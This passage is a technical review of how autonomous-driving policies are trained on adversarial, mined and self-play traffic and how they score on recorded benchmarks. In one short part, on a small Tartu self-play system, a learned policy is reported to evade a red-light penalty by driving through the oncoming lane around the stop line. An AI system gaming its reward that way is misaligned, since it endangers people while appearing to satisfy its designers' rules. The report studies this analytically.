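CAT reduced crashes by about a third in Zhang and colleagues' experiment but made no difference in Kim and Choi's. The most likely reason is that the later study used CAT without its loop. Kim and Choi describe training on 1,000 scenarios that each method had produced, which suggests a fixed set rather than one updated during training. In the original study, fixed attacks reduced crashes by 2.7 percentage points, less than half of CAT's 6.5.

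The choice of recordings probably mattered too. Zhang and colleagues selected scenes with complex interactions. Kim and Choi found that CAT could make a collision scenario from only 8.9% of their raw recordings, compared with 74.1% for COSTER. CAT would therefore need more than 11,000 such recordings to make 1,000 scenarios. The recordings that work are those in which another car is already close to the ego vehicle, so the training set may cover a narrow range of situations.

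Each team's method did best in that team's own test, which may also be because researchers know how to tune their own system and have less reason to tune a competitor's. A test by an outside group that trained policies with both methods, with CAT's loop switched on, would be more useful than another generator.

### Implausible attacks and crashes nobody could avoid

Critics object that altered scenarios may show behaviour that no driver would produce, or danger that no driver could escape. Kim and Choi measured one kind of implausibility, the share of attackers that cross the road boundary. It was 10% for COSTER, 12% for CAT, 19% for SEAL and 62% for Adv-BMT. The policy trained on Adv-BMT's scenarios was the only one clearly worse than the control, which fits the objection. Among the other three methods, however, a higher share did not always mean a worse policy. SEAL's attackers left the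 road more often than CAT's, but the policy trained on SEAL's scenarios did better on the hard set.

Most of Adv-BMT's problems come from where it places the new vehicle. When Kim and Choi combined its random placement with their own path network, 52% of attackers still left the road, compared with 19% when they combined their own placement with Adv-BMT's path network. They didn't train policies on these hybrids, so their results don't show whether fixing the placement also fixes the policies' driving.

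Unavoidable crashes are a separate problem, because an attack can be perfectly realistic and still leave no way out. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, argue that a generator which seeks maximum danger will often end up there, and they limit the attacker by what the ego vehicle could still do. Let $h(s)$ be positive if the ego vehicle is too close to another vehicle in state $s$, and negative otherwise. They define

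$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\max_{t}\, h(s_t),$$

the worst moment of the drive under the best possible policy $\pi$, starting from $s$. If $V^*(s) \le 0$, some policy can stay safe from there on. All such states together form the *largest feasible region*.

Chen and colleagues estimate $V^*$ from stored drives by several driving programs, including drives that ended badly. They then train an attacker that earns reward for threatening the ego vehicle only while the ego vehicle remains inside the region. If a move takes the ego vehicle outside, the attacker learns to bring it back inside.

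At simulated junctions in one CARLA town, an unrestricted attacker made a capable driving program crash in 37.5% of runs. With FREA's limit on the attacker, the crash rate fell to 5%, and near misses were still more frequent than in standard traffic. The *infeasible ratio*, Chen and colleagues' measure of how much of the driving falls outside the region, improved much less, from 36% to 31%. They also acknowledge that the estimated region shifts with the training settings and that their attackers often break traffic rules. FREA therefore reduces unavoidable danger without removing it. They used it to test driving programs, not to train them, and used no recorded traffic, so their results don't show whether avoidable threats make better training.

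*Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, 2024), a study from the company Waabi, provides better evidence on that point. A "teacher" policy controls some of the cars in a recorded highway scene and earns reward when the "student" crashes, but loses reward if it can't drive the same scene safely itself. Another term keeps both policies close to recorded human driving. To show what each term contributes, the study removes them one at a time and measures collision rates on two sets of scenes that the teacher didn't generate, recorded highway scenes and more than 100 hand-designed emergencies.

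| Teacher's scenarios must be | Collisions, recorded highway (%) | Collisions, emergencies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable and realistic | 0.00 | 8.78 |
| Realistic only | 1.75 | 2.14 |
| Solvable only | 2.33 | 18.62 |
| Neither | 2.48 | 16.37 |

When the teacher did not have to solve its own scenarios, it made the student much better in emergencies but worse in ordinary traffic, where the student swerved and braked violently for no reason. Milder responses had kept ending in crashes during training, so the student had learned to take extreme evasive action. Of the studies that altered recordings, this one shows the trade-off between the two skills most clearly. Requiring scenarios to be solvable helped only when they were also realistic.

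CAT and COSTER have no such check, yet their policies still drove as well as the control in ordinary scenes. Presumably enough of their threats were avoidable, or survivable with ordinary braking. Unpreventable cases are still worth filtering out because they waste training time and, in large numbers, can distort a policy's behavior.

### Selecting hard cases from real logs

With enough recordings, researchers can find dangerous situations without inventing an attacker. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used more than 100,000 miles of Waymo driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They trained a classifier on about 86,000 human-labelled segments to predict whether Waymo's planner would have a collision or near miss in a re-simulated segment. They then ranked four million segments by this prediction and trained policies on the hardest 1% (40,000 segments),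 the hardest 10%, or the full dataset.

Their main policy combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the recorded drivers. Failure means colliding or leaving the road, and route progress is measured relative to the recorded driver's. Each figure covers three training runs.

| Policy and training data | Failures, hardest 1% (%) | Failures, all scenes (%) | Route progress, all scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
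| Combined, all data | 3.72 ± 0.62 | 3.35 ± 0.31 | 95.3 ± 8.6 |
| Combined, hardest 10% | 2.59 ± 0.31 | 2.81 ± 0.26 | 87.6 ± 0.6 |
| Combined, hardest 1% | 3.61 ± 0.87 | 3.38 ± 0.48 | 75.0 ± 17.2 |
| Reinforcement only, all data | 5.29 ± 0.66 | 6.66 ± 0.44 | 77.8 ± 8.2 |
| Reinforcement only, hardest 1% | 4.15 ± 0.31 | 5.98 ± 1.03 | 75.6 ± 2.2 |

Training on the hardest 10% gave the fewest failures in both tests, but this advantage disappeared with the hardest 1%.

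Route progress fell from 95% to 88% to 75% as the training set became harder, which suggests that ordinary driving got worse, although failures alone show no sign of this. With three runs and large spreads, the drops aren't statistically significant (Welch tests give $p \approx 0.27$ and $p \approx 0.17$ against training on all data), but they go in the expected direction.

The reward explains at least part of the slowness, because it penalises closeness to other vehicles and to the road edge but has no term for progress. The policy trained by reinforcement alone made only 78% of the human driver's progress even with all the ordinary data, so training mostly on hard cases can't be the cause there. Lu and colleagues found that adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost progress with no major loss of safety. Researchers should test this simpler fix before attributing timid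 driving to dangerous training scenarios.

Log replay also inflates the number of failures. In 15 of the 40 failures of the combined policy that Lu and colleagues examined, the ego vehicle had strayed from the recorded drive and a replayed car ran into it.

Selected cases have advantages over altered ones because the attacker is a real road user and somebody actually drove through the situation, but such cases are scarce. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues tried a similar selection on just over 1,000 highway logs, fine-tuning an imitation policy on scenes where it had failed. Its collision rate fell from 40% to 28% in hand-designed emergencies but rose from 1.9% to 4.3% on recorded highways. Adversarially altering the same logs brought the rates down to 13% and 1.4%, respectively. For a group without a fleet of cars, altering recordings appears to be the better choice.

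### The same hundred threats, two different planners

All the policies so far in this section learned at least partly by trial and error in simulation. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) instead used supervised fine-tuning, in which an already trained planner learns to copy a given answer. It fine-tuned UniAD and SparseDrive, which turn camera images into a path for the next few seconds.

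This method trains planners to copy an escape from danger, so it can't use unavoidable crashes. A program builds an editable three-dimensional scene from each of 53 recordings in nuScenes, a public driving dataset. It sends one of the recorded cars towards a point on the ego vehicle's route, timed so that both arrive together, and then searches for a way for the ego vehicle to escape by steering or braking. It rejects head-on threats from moving cars if it finds no way to steer round them. After checks on geometry and image quality, 188 scenarios remained. Theocharous and colleagues fine-tuned each planner on 100 of them together with 100 ordinary scenes.

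The researchers used NeuroNCAP to test how well the planner handled emergencies. In this benchmark, the planner's decisions move a simulated car through photorealistic scenes in which another car is on a collision course with it. For ordinary driving, they measured only how far the planned path was from the human driver's after three seconds, and how often the planned path would have hit something.

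| Planner | Collisions, NeuroNCAP (%) | Path error, ordinary (m) | Planned collisions, ordinary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, before | 66.7 | 1.77 | 1.01 |
| UniAD, after | 65.2 | 1.73 | 0.96 |
| SparseDrive, before | 52.7 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| SparseDrive, after | 28.2 | 1.62 | 0.34 |

SparseDrive's collision rate nearly halved, but its paths in ordinary driving moved further from those of human drivers. UniAD's ordinary driving held steady, but it barely improved in emergencies, even though it had learned to reproduce the escape paths well, with its path error on new altered scenes falling from 16.8 to 2.0 metres. Copying the right path from a fixed situation evidently didn't prepare it for situations created by its own earlier decisions.

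Theocharous and colleagues suggest that the planners' designs explain the difference. SparseDrive picks from a set of typical path shapes, and they had added nine evasive ones to its original 18. Adding the shapes without the fine-tuning made it worse, with a 57.0% collision rate, so the training was essential. They didn't run the same fine-tuning on ordinary scenes only, which would show how much of the gain came from the threats. The 2,000 test runs also come from just 20 scenario combinations with 100 random variations each, so they are far less varied than 2,000 separate scenarios would be.

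A larger path error doesn't necessarily mean worse driving, because there is usually more than one safe path. But the result agrees with another from the Waabi study, in which Zhang, Biswas and colleagues trained two planners on the hand-designed emergencies alone and then ran them on recorded highway scenes. Neither planner collided with anything. One covered about the same distance as an expert planner, while the other covered 39% less, compared with 5% less when it had trained on highway recordings. Both trained on the same emergencies, so how much worse a planner gets at ordinary driving depends on the planner as well as on how dangerous its training scenarios are.

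## Policies trained by self-play and tested on recorded scenarios

In self-play, copies of one policy drive all or most of the vehicles and learn together, so nobody has to script or record the traffic. Policies trained this way provide the strongest evidence that driving skill learned in artificial traffic carries over to recorded scenarios. The best of them outscore hand-designed planners. But they didn't learn from handcrafted emergencies, and most of their practice is ordinary driving, so their success doesn't contradict SAD-RL's poor result.

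These policies learn without *demonstrations* (recorded human driving for the policy to copy), but their training can still use real-world data. *SHRED* (2026) uses procedurally generated starting states for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but other systems start every episode from a logged scene, and many use real road maps.

### How Gigaflow produces its traffic

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a system from Apple that uses artificial maps and starting states rather than real ones. The maps are based on eight from the CARLA simulator, with 136 km of lanes in total. Gigaflow randomly stretches, shears or mirrors them, places up to 150 road users at random positions, and gives each a random destination.

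One neural network controls all of them, including the pedestrians and cyclists. If they all behaved alike, the policy would learn to deal with only one kind of driver. Each agent therefore gets its own vehicle characteristics and its own reward. In simplified form, agent $i$ receives

$$r_i = \sum_k w_{i,k}\, r_{i,k},$$

where the terms $r_{i,k}$ cover reaching the goal, collisions, lane-keeping, red lights, stop signs and harsh acceleration, and the program draws the weights $w_{i,k}$ at random. An agent with a low weight on red lights will often run them, and a few agents even drive against the traffic. Each agent observes its own weights but not those of the others, so it has to allow for both careful and reckless drivers.

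A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It has about a trillion steps, counting each vehicle's steps separately.

As the policy improves, most of the self-play driving becomes uneventful, so the training program discards up to 80% of the steps, those where the action turned out about as well as predicted. These steps add almost nothing to the gradient, so Liu and Feng's argument about rare events applies here. The program keeps the steps that the policy still gets wrong, which can include ordinary situations as well as the kind of emergencies an engineer would write in advance.

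### Three benchmarks without further training

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the finished policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator that runs Waymo scenes. The CARLA routes are one to three kilometres long and contain hand-designed events based on common pre-crash situations, so CARLA measures transfer to handcrafted scenarios. nuPlan and Waymax use short recorded scenes that cover less than 100 metres.

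Gigaflow did better than the previous best system on all three benchmarks. On nuPlan, it scored 93.8, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner. On Waymax, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios, or about 0.4%.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe these tests as taking place "amidst human drivers", which is only partly accurate, because versions of the IDM control the other cars in both recorded benchmarks. In Waymax those cars follow the recorded drivers' paths but not their speeds, and in nuPlan they follow the lane centre. The roads, opening positions and routes are real, but the other cars' reactions are simulated.

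The team also examined every collision. On Waymax, it attributes 56% to IDM cars that made a collision unavoidable, for example by swerving into the ego vehicle, and 42% to scenes that began with two road users overlapping. It considers only five collisions avoidable, or about one per 8,800 scenarios. On nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the team blames none of them on the policy. The team may have judged its own system leniently, but it published videos of all the failures, so others can check.

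"Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play" reports 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but this figure comes from a simulation in which copies of the policy drove all the vehicles, so it isn't evidence of how the policy performs in recorded traffic.

The results also provide little evidence about motorway driving. Dividing the distance by the driving time gives an average training speed of about 19 km/h, including stops, and both recorded benchmarks consist mainly of city driving. These benchmarks don't test whether Gigaflow can cope with the much faster traffic in highD.

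### What a smaller system kept and lost

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach with far less computing power in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They want to deploy a policy in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. The starting states are artificial. Each episode places 32 vehicles at random in an area 200 metres square, along with parked cars and pedestrians who follow fixed paths.

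They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The Deep Sets network condenses all nearby objects into a short summary and has a memory. The Transformer can relate every object to every other but takes only the current moment as input. Because the Transformer runs more slowly, it trained on 57 years of driving in the available time, compared with 630 years for Deep Sets.

| | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
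|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving score, official test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA driving score, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA driving score, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax score (%) | 93.61 | 96.35 | 99.16 |
| Waymax collisions (%) | 4.32 | 2.20 | 0.43 |

The CARLA driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for each violation. Despite the low scores, collision avoidance appears to have transferred, since the Transformer hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. It lost points mainly on navigation and traffic rules.

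Many of the rule violations occurred because the policy had not been trained to stop at stop signs. Tartu has few stop signs, so Sisask and colleagues treated all stop lines in training as give-way lines, and in CARLA the policy then drove through stop signs. The team watched 117 of these violations. In 62% there was nobody to give way to, in 14% the policy created real danger, and in the rest it gave way but in the wrong place.

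They also examined 110 red-light violations. In about 84%, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which CARLA penalises but their own simulator does not. In the other 16%, the policy avoided the training penalty by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane. The penalty applied only to crossing the line, which covered only the car's own lane.

During training, the simulator varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%, but did not include this variation in the policy's input. Policies trained without the variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. A policy can therefore fail a transfer test because the simulated car handles differently, even if its decisions about traffic are sound.

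The scores are closer on Waymax, where traffic rules matter less, but the Transformer still collided five times as often as Gigaflow. Recorded human drives replayed in the same test collided in 0.61% of scenarios, slightly more often than Gigaflow and clearly less often than the Transformer. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures. About a third involved hitting the road edge, and in another fifth, a vehicle appeared directly in front of the ego vehicle or inside it.

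It isn't clear which difference from Gigaflow mattered most, since the map, network size, reward and amount of training all changed. More experience doesn't guarantee a better policy, because Deep Sets had eleven times as much experience as the Transformer but did worse on Waymax.

### Habits that work only among copies

Some failures happened because the policy relied on other cars to cooperate. In CARLA, it would pull out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars braked in time, then stood facing each other because neither gave way. In 11% of the Waymax failures, the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it.

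An experiment on the Tartu map suggests how such habits arise. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide at constant speed. The same policy drove both cars and never crashed. But the car on the main road gave way in 59% of encounters, and hiding the stop line changed the outcome in only one. The two copies of the policy evidently have a reliable way to settle who goes first, but it differs from the traffic code, which leads a human driver on the main road to expect the other car to wait.

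Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measure the harm from such private conventions in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Their training is the least synthetic so far in this section, because the roads, starting positions and destinations all come from Waymo logs and only the driving in between is artificial. The reward is 1 for arriving and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.

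A policy trained by self-play without human demonstrations collided in 1.0% of cases when copies of it drove the other vehicles, and in 2.7% when the other vehicles replayed their recorded motion. It also drove very fast, typically finishing in 3.8 seconds, compared with 6.4 seconds for a policy trained with 30 minutes of human driving.

Those 30 minutes consist of 200 nine-second drives. Cornelisse and colleagues first train a network $\tau$ to copy them. They then train the policy $\pi_\theta$ by self-play with an added penalty for departing from $\tau$:

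$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_a \tau(a|o)\log\frac{\tau(a|o)}{\pi_\theta(a|o)}\right].$$

Here $o$ is what the policy observes and $a$ is an action. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the policy rarely takes actions to which the copying network assigns high probability. With $\lambda = 0.075$ the penalty is weak, so the policy can still depart from human habits where that earns enough reward. It needs this freedom because the copying network alone had an overall score of only 37% in recorded scenarios. The overall score is the share of runs in which the vehicle reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

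On 10,000 randomly chosen scenarios with replayed traffic, the penalty reduced at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%. A collision counts as at fault if the ego vehicle was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. The share of at-fault collisions with a change in speed above 15 mph, where serious injury becomes much more likely, also fell from 23% to 2%.

Yet the overall score barely reflected the improvement, at 96.7% without human data and 96.8% with it. The policy with human data left the road more often (1.4% versus 0.6%). Collisions that weren't its fault, calculated by subtraction, also rose from 0.6% to 1.3%, perhaps because a slower car spends more time among replayed vehicles that can't avoid it.

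Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies directly against replayed traffic, and each type of policy did best in the kind of traffic it was trained in. The replay-trained policies had the lowest at-fault collision rate in the replay test, 0.2 to 0.3%, but did worse than the self-play policies when copies of the same policy drove every vehicle. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) likewise concludes that a large amount of self-play alone doesn't prepare a policy for other traffic models.

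*SPACeR* (2025) uses a stronger human reference. It anchors self-play to a large model trained on the full Waymo dataset, about 500,000 scenarios, and takes starting positions and goals from the logs. Wu and colleagues compare it with TerraZero, which uses no demonstrations, on a benchmark that measures how closely simulated road users match the statistics of recorded ones. For vehicles, SPACeR scored 0.741 and TerraZero 0.740. For pedestrians and cyclists, SPACeR scored 0.729 and TerraZero 0.688. Varied traffic and a detailed reward can apparently replace human data for cars, but less so for pedestrians and cyclists.

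### How many maps a policy needs

In MetaDrive, training on more block-built maps didn't improve results on Waymo scenarios, but training on more Waymo maps helps a great deal. Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies on 10 to 50,000 Waymo scenes and tested them in 200 held-out scenes in which the ego vehicle's path crosses many others. They ran each scene ten times with replayed traffic. The table gives the overall score, called the HR (human-replay) score in this test, and the at-fault collision rate, both in percent.

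| Scenes in training | Overall score, no human driving | Overall score, 30 minutes | At-fault collisions, no human driving | At-fault collisions, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.2 | 42.5 | 46.2 | 34.6 |
| 100 | 59.8 | 72.2 | 29.9 | 18.0 |
| 1,000 | 86.8 | 89.7 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 89.1 | 92.6 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 50,000 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 4.9 | 2.6 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the first thousand scenes, and the later gains are small enough to be partly luck. Cornelisse and colleagues report a standard error of 0.6 points for the 90.8%, calculated as if the 2,000 runs were independent. If repeated runs of a scene nearly always end the same way, the standard error is closer to 2 points. Training also adds noise. With 100 scenes, for instance, 3 hours of human driving gave a lower score (65.8%) than 30 minutes did, though more data should help.

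Adding human driving to the training data raised the score at every number of scenes, a pattern that is hard to attribute to chance. The gain was 11 to 12 points with 100 scenes or fewer and 2 to 4 points with more. With 1,000 scenes, adding 30 minutes of human driving raised the score about as much as adding 9,000 scenes. Part of the large gain with few scenes may come from seeing more places, since the 200 demonstrations come from up to 200 different places and a policy trained on ten scenes has otherwise seen only ten. The benefit also depends on the test traffic. When the IDM drove the other cars, the policies trained on 50,000 scenes scored 89.3% without human driving and 89.0% with it.

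Performance probably depends on the number of different situations in training, and the number of maps is a poor measure of that. This could explain why Gigaflow did well with only eight maps, a result that seems to contradict the table. Each Waymo scene has fixed starting positions and destinations, so a policy trained on ten scenes always starts from the same ten setups. Gigaflow generates new positions, destinations and map distortions every time.

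TerraZero tests more directly whether policies have to be trained on real roads. Wu and colleagues trained five policies by the same method and changed only the source of the maps: Waymo, all of nuPlan, only its American cities, only Las Vegas, or five artificial CARLA towns. They tested each policy with replayed traffic in Waymo scenes and in nuPlan scenes from four cities. Their safety score is the lowest of four measures: at-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving direction and time-to-collision. The score, averaged over the test locations, ranged from 0.722 for the policy trained on CARLA towns to 0.740 for the best policy.

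The earlier comparisons of generated and recorded roads lacked this control. Here, the advantage of real roads was less than 2 points. This estimate is rough because each policy drove only about 500 test scenarios. If each scenario is treated roughly as a pass or a fail, the standard error for one policy is about 2 points, so the true advantage could be several points. It is still unlikely to approach the halving of success that Feng and colleagues found with block-built roads and rule-driven traffic.

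The policy trained on American cities also drove normally in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. It scored 0.747 for how well it matched recorded traffic there, and a policy trained on Singapore's roads scored 0.748. It had evidently learned to follow the direction of the lane rather than simply keep right.

### Staged hazards in ordinary traffic

Of these systems, TerraZero comes closest to training on handcrafted emergencies. The company Applied Intuition developed it and ran the tests. Road maps were the only real data used to train the policies reported for the driving benchmarks, which don't use the simulator's option to start from logged positions.

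The hazards that the program adds to the randomly placed traffic come from engineer-written templates:

- roadworks, with cones that narrow or close a lane and sometimes a worker beside them
- crashed cars, arranged as a rear-end chain, a side-on collision or a scattered group
- pedestrians who use a crossing alone or in groups, or walk into the road elsewhere
- cars driven by the IDM in a cautious, normal or assertive style, or by a rule-based planner

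The mix changes between episodes. The simulator also hides the goal from 30% of the vehicles so that the policy learns to follow the road without one.

Wu and colleagues tested the TerraZero policy on InterPlan, a benchmark made by adding roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and difficult lane changes to recorded nuPlan scenes. It scored 70.87 out of 100 on the 80 official scenarios and 71.31 on a larger set of 335. The best earlier planner, the rule-based SPDM, scored 63.66 on the official set. SPDM does this well only when it considers 60 possible paths at each step, a setting that lowers its score on the ordinary scenarios of val14. The same TerraZero policy also scored highest among the planners compared on val14.

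A policy can practise on engineer-written hazards and still drive well in ordinary recorded scenes. The policy lost most of its InterPlan points for slow progress, on which it scored 67.1, but it scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions. It may be somewhat hesitant around hazards, but its progress score on val14 was 92.9, close to Gigaflow's 93.6, so any hesitation didn't carry over to normal traffic.

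It is less certain that the hazards produced the InterPlan result, because Wu and colleagues credit them but don't compare the policy with one trained without them. The training and the benchmark both add roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalkers to real roads, so the benchmark tests transfer to new places and new arrangements of hazards, but not to new kinds of hazard.

Several differences in training could each explain why SAD-RL did worse than Gigaflow. Its policies trained only on emergencies, among cars that never reacted, and for about a millionth as many steps. In self-play, dangerous situations arise during otherwise uneventful driving when vehicles get in each other's way, so the policy learns when to do nothing as well as how to react. Self-play also comes much closer to meeting Jiang and colleagues' condition that every test scenario should have some chance of appearing in training.

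The self-play results show that artificial traffic can adequately prepare a policy for recorded scenarios. They don't show whether training only on emergencies would be enough, given a trillion steps and reactive traffic. TerraZero's simulator could probably be used to test this, because the frequency of hazards is adjustable. Raising it until every episode forces the policy to act would reproduce SAD-RL's training conditions at full scale.

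## How the recorded test is built: choice of situations and behaviour of other cars

Gigaflow and TerraZero scored highly on recorded scenarios, but such scores depend on which scenarios are chosen and how the other cars in them behave. Changing either can shift a policy's score by 20 points or more. The best evidence comes from BehaviorBench, a test suite that Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues present in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. It runs policies on two sets of 1,000 recorded Waymo scenes, with eight kinds of traffic in each set, so each policy gets sixteen scores.

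### Two drivers and a score

One of the two most important programs here is a self-play policy called PPO, after its learning algorithm. It trained for 100 billion steps, about a tenth as many as Gigaflow. Its reward covers only arriving, colliding and leaving the road.

The second is PDM-Closed (PDM for short), the hand-written planner that Gigaflow narrowly beat on nuPlan. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, explain how it works. PDM follows the centre line of its lane and repeats four steps:

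1. It assumes that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction.
2. It drafts 15 short drives by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centre line or a metre to either side. The IDM keeps each draft at a distance from the car ahead.
3. It simulates four seconds of each draft and scores the result for safety, progress, rule-following and comfort.
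4. It drives the best draft, or brakes hard if even that one would crash within two seconds.

PDM can't change lanes, which turns out to matter a great deal.

BehaviorBench scores each scene with the formula

$$(1-C)\,(1-R)\,G\,\left(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{alignment}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centre}}\right).$$

$C$ is 1 if the ego vehicle caused a collision, $R$ is 1 if it left the road, and $G$ is 1 if it reached its goal; each is otherwise 0. The three style terms lie between 0 and 1. Comfort falls with harsh acceleration, alignment is the share of time the ego vehicle points within 15 degrees of the lane's direction, and the last term falls as the vehicle strays from the lane centre. Failed drives score 0, and the style terms determine the score of successful ones. The published score is the average over all scenes, multiplied by 100.

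### Random scenes and interactive scenes

For the first set, Distelzweig and colleagues drew 1,000 scenes at random from Waymo's validation data. For the second, they ranked scenes by an interactivity measure and took the top 1,000:

$$S_{\text{int}} = \lambda \sum_i w_i \min\left(\frac{c_i}{\tau_i},\, 1\right).$$

Each $c_i$ is a quantity measured in the recording, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\tau_i$ is the value at which it earns full marks.

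| Quantity $c_i$ | Weight $w_i$ | Full marks at $\tau_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Road users whose recorded path crosses the ego vehicle's | 0.30 | 4 |
| Time steps with a time-to-collision below 3 seconds | 0.20 | 60 |
| Changes in the ego vehicle's acceleration, weighted by closeness to others | 0.15 | 60 |
| Changes in its steering, weighted the same way | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Road users within 40 metres at the start | 0.10 | 10 |
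| Distance to the goal in metres | 0.10 | 100 |

The factor $\lambda$ is 1 if reaching the goal requires a turn or a lane change, and 0.5 otherwise. For example, a scene with four crossing paths, 30 close time steps, ten neighbours, a goal 50 metres away, and half the maximum score for acceleration and steering has a sum of 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.70. If the route goes straight ahead in one lane, the final value is 0.35, and no scene with such a route can exceed 0.5.

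An advantage of this measure is that it does not use any planner's results. Test14-hard, a popular set of difficult nuPlan scenes, lacks this advantage because it consists of the 272 scenes on which PDM did worst, according to *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025). But the factor $\lambda$ favours scenes that need a turn or a lane change, and PDM can manage only one of the two. The measure also depends on how the recorded driver behaved, so a scene may rank low because a careful driver slowed down early, even though a less careful policy could get into trouble there.

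The next table shows how the choice of situations affects four programs. In all four tests, most of the other cars follow the IDM. The hybrid uses PDM by default and switches to PPO when all 15 of PDM's drafts score zero. DiffusionPlanner learned by imitating recorded drivers.

| Test | PDM | PPO | Hybrid | DiffusionPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, random | 63.7 | 58.8 | 65.8 | not tested |
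| Waymo, interactive | 24.0 | 46.7 | 48.5 | not tested |
| nuPlan val14 | 92.1 | 67.2 | 92.5 | 82.8 |
| InterPlan | 41.7 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 25.8 |

PDM beats PPO on random Waymo scenes but gets about half PPO's score on interactive ones. The two would tie if about 18% of the scenes came from the interactive set and the rest from the random one, by the mixture calculation used earlier for critical situations. A researcher could therefore make either program win with a defensible choice of scenes.

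Distelzweig and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that PDM's caution is enough in routine traffic but fails where a driver has to negotiate. The detailed results support only part of this explanation. PPO reached the goal more often than PDM in both the interactive scenes (80.2% vs. 24.8%) and the random ones (92.2% vs. 67.7%). It also left the road less often. In the random scenes, the two had about the same at-fault collision rate (1.4% for PPO and 1.2% for PDM).

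PDM leads on the random set only because of style. It earns about 94% of the available marks on a successful drive, while PPO earns about 64% because its driving is jerky and its lane-keeping loose. If safe arrival were worth a fifth of the marks and style four-fifths, PPO would lead on the random set too, by about 65.5 to 64.5. The ranking therefore flips because of the situations and the scoring formula together. Someone who cares about safe arrival would rank PPO first on both sets.

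### From val14 to InterPlan

The same pattern appears on nuPlan, though with a different PPO policy, trained on nuPlan's maps. The val14 set contains 1,118 scenes, with up to 100 for each of 14 common situations. Each scene's score is a weighted average of progress, time-to-collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort. An at-fault collision, leaving the road, driving the wrong way or failing to make progress cuts the score, usually to zero.

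PDM scores 92 on val14 even though it is a simple program that can't change lanes. One reason is that Dauner and colleagues designed its internal scoring to closely resemble nuPlan's metrics, so PDM picks the draft that should score highest. That is a legitimate way to build a planner, but it gives PDM an advantage over a policy trained for something else. The other reason is that val14 rarely requires more than following a lane.

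Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, checked this by examining the 51 val14 scenes in which PDM scored below 60%. They expected these to be the interesting ones, but most weren't:

- In 20 scenes the simulation had failed. The ego vehicle started off the road or too close to an obstacle, or an object suddenly appeared in front of it.
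- In 8 scenes an IDM car behaved dangerously, for instance by running a red light.
- In 13 scenes PDM made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line.
- The other 10 scenes involved collisions with pedestrians (6) or during merges (4).

A search found no scene in which the ego vehicle had to negotiate a lane change. A second check covered all scenes with a lane-change label in which PDM scored below 90%, and the route didn't require the change in any of them.

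They built InterPlan, the set of altered nuPlan scenes on which TerraZero also did well, to fill this gap. It has ten scenes for each of eight situations: roadworks, an accident site, jaywalkers, squeezing past a parked vehicle, overtaking one using the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. The ego vehicle keeps its recorded starting state. The jaywalkers start to cross when the ego vehicle approaches, so it always has a chance to react. For the lane changes, the designers moved the goal to another lane, up to three lanes away in one example, and added cars to the road. Some of these cars brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while others react only once it has fully merged.

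They also changed the scoring so that completed lane changes count towards the average and a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero. In the overtaking and accident scenes, driving in the oncoming lane carries no penalty because there is no other way past.

PDM's score falls from 92 to 42 on InterPlan, and even 42 overstates how well it drives. More than half of that total comes from the three lane-change categories. PDM scored 62 in each without once reaching the goal lane, because it earned marks for staying safely where it was. PPO also scored 42, but it often gets past the obstacle, though badly, while PDM rarely gets past it at all. PPO covered more of the route (70% against 45%) but scored only 11 for comfort, compared with 94 for PDM, and 61 for driving in the right direction, compared with 100.

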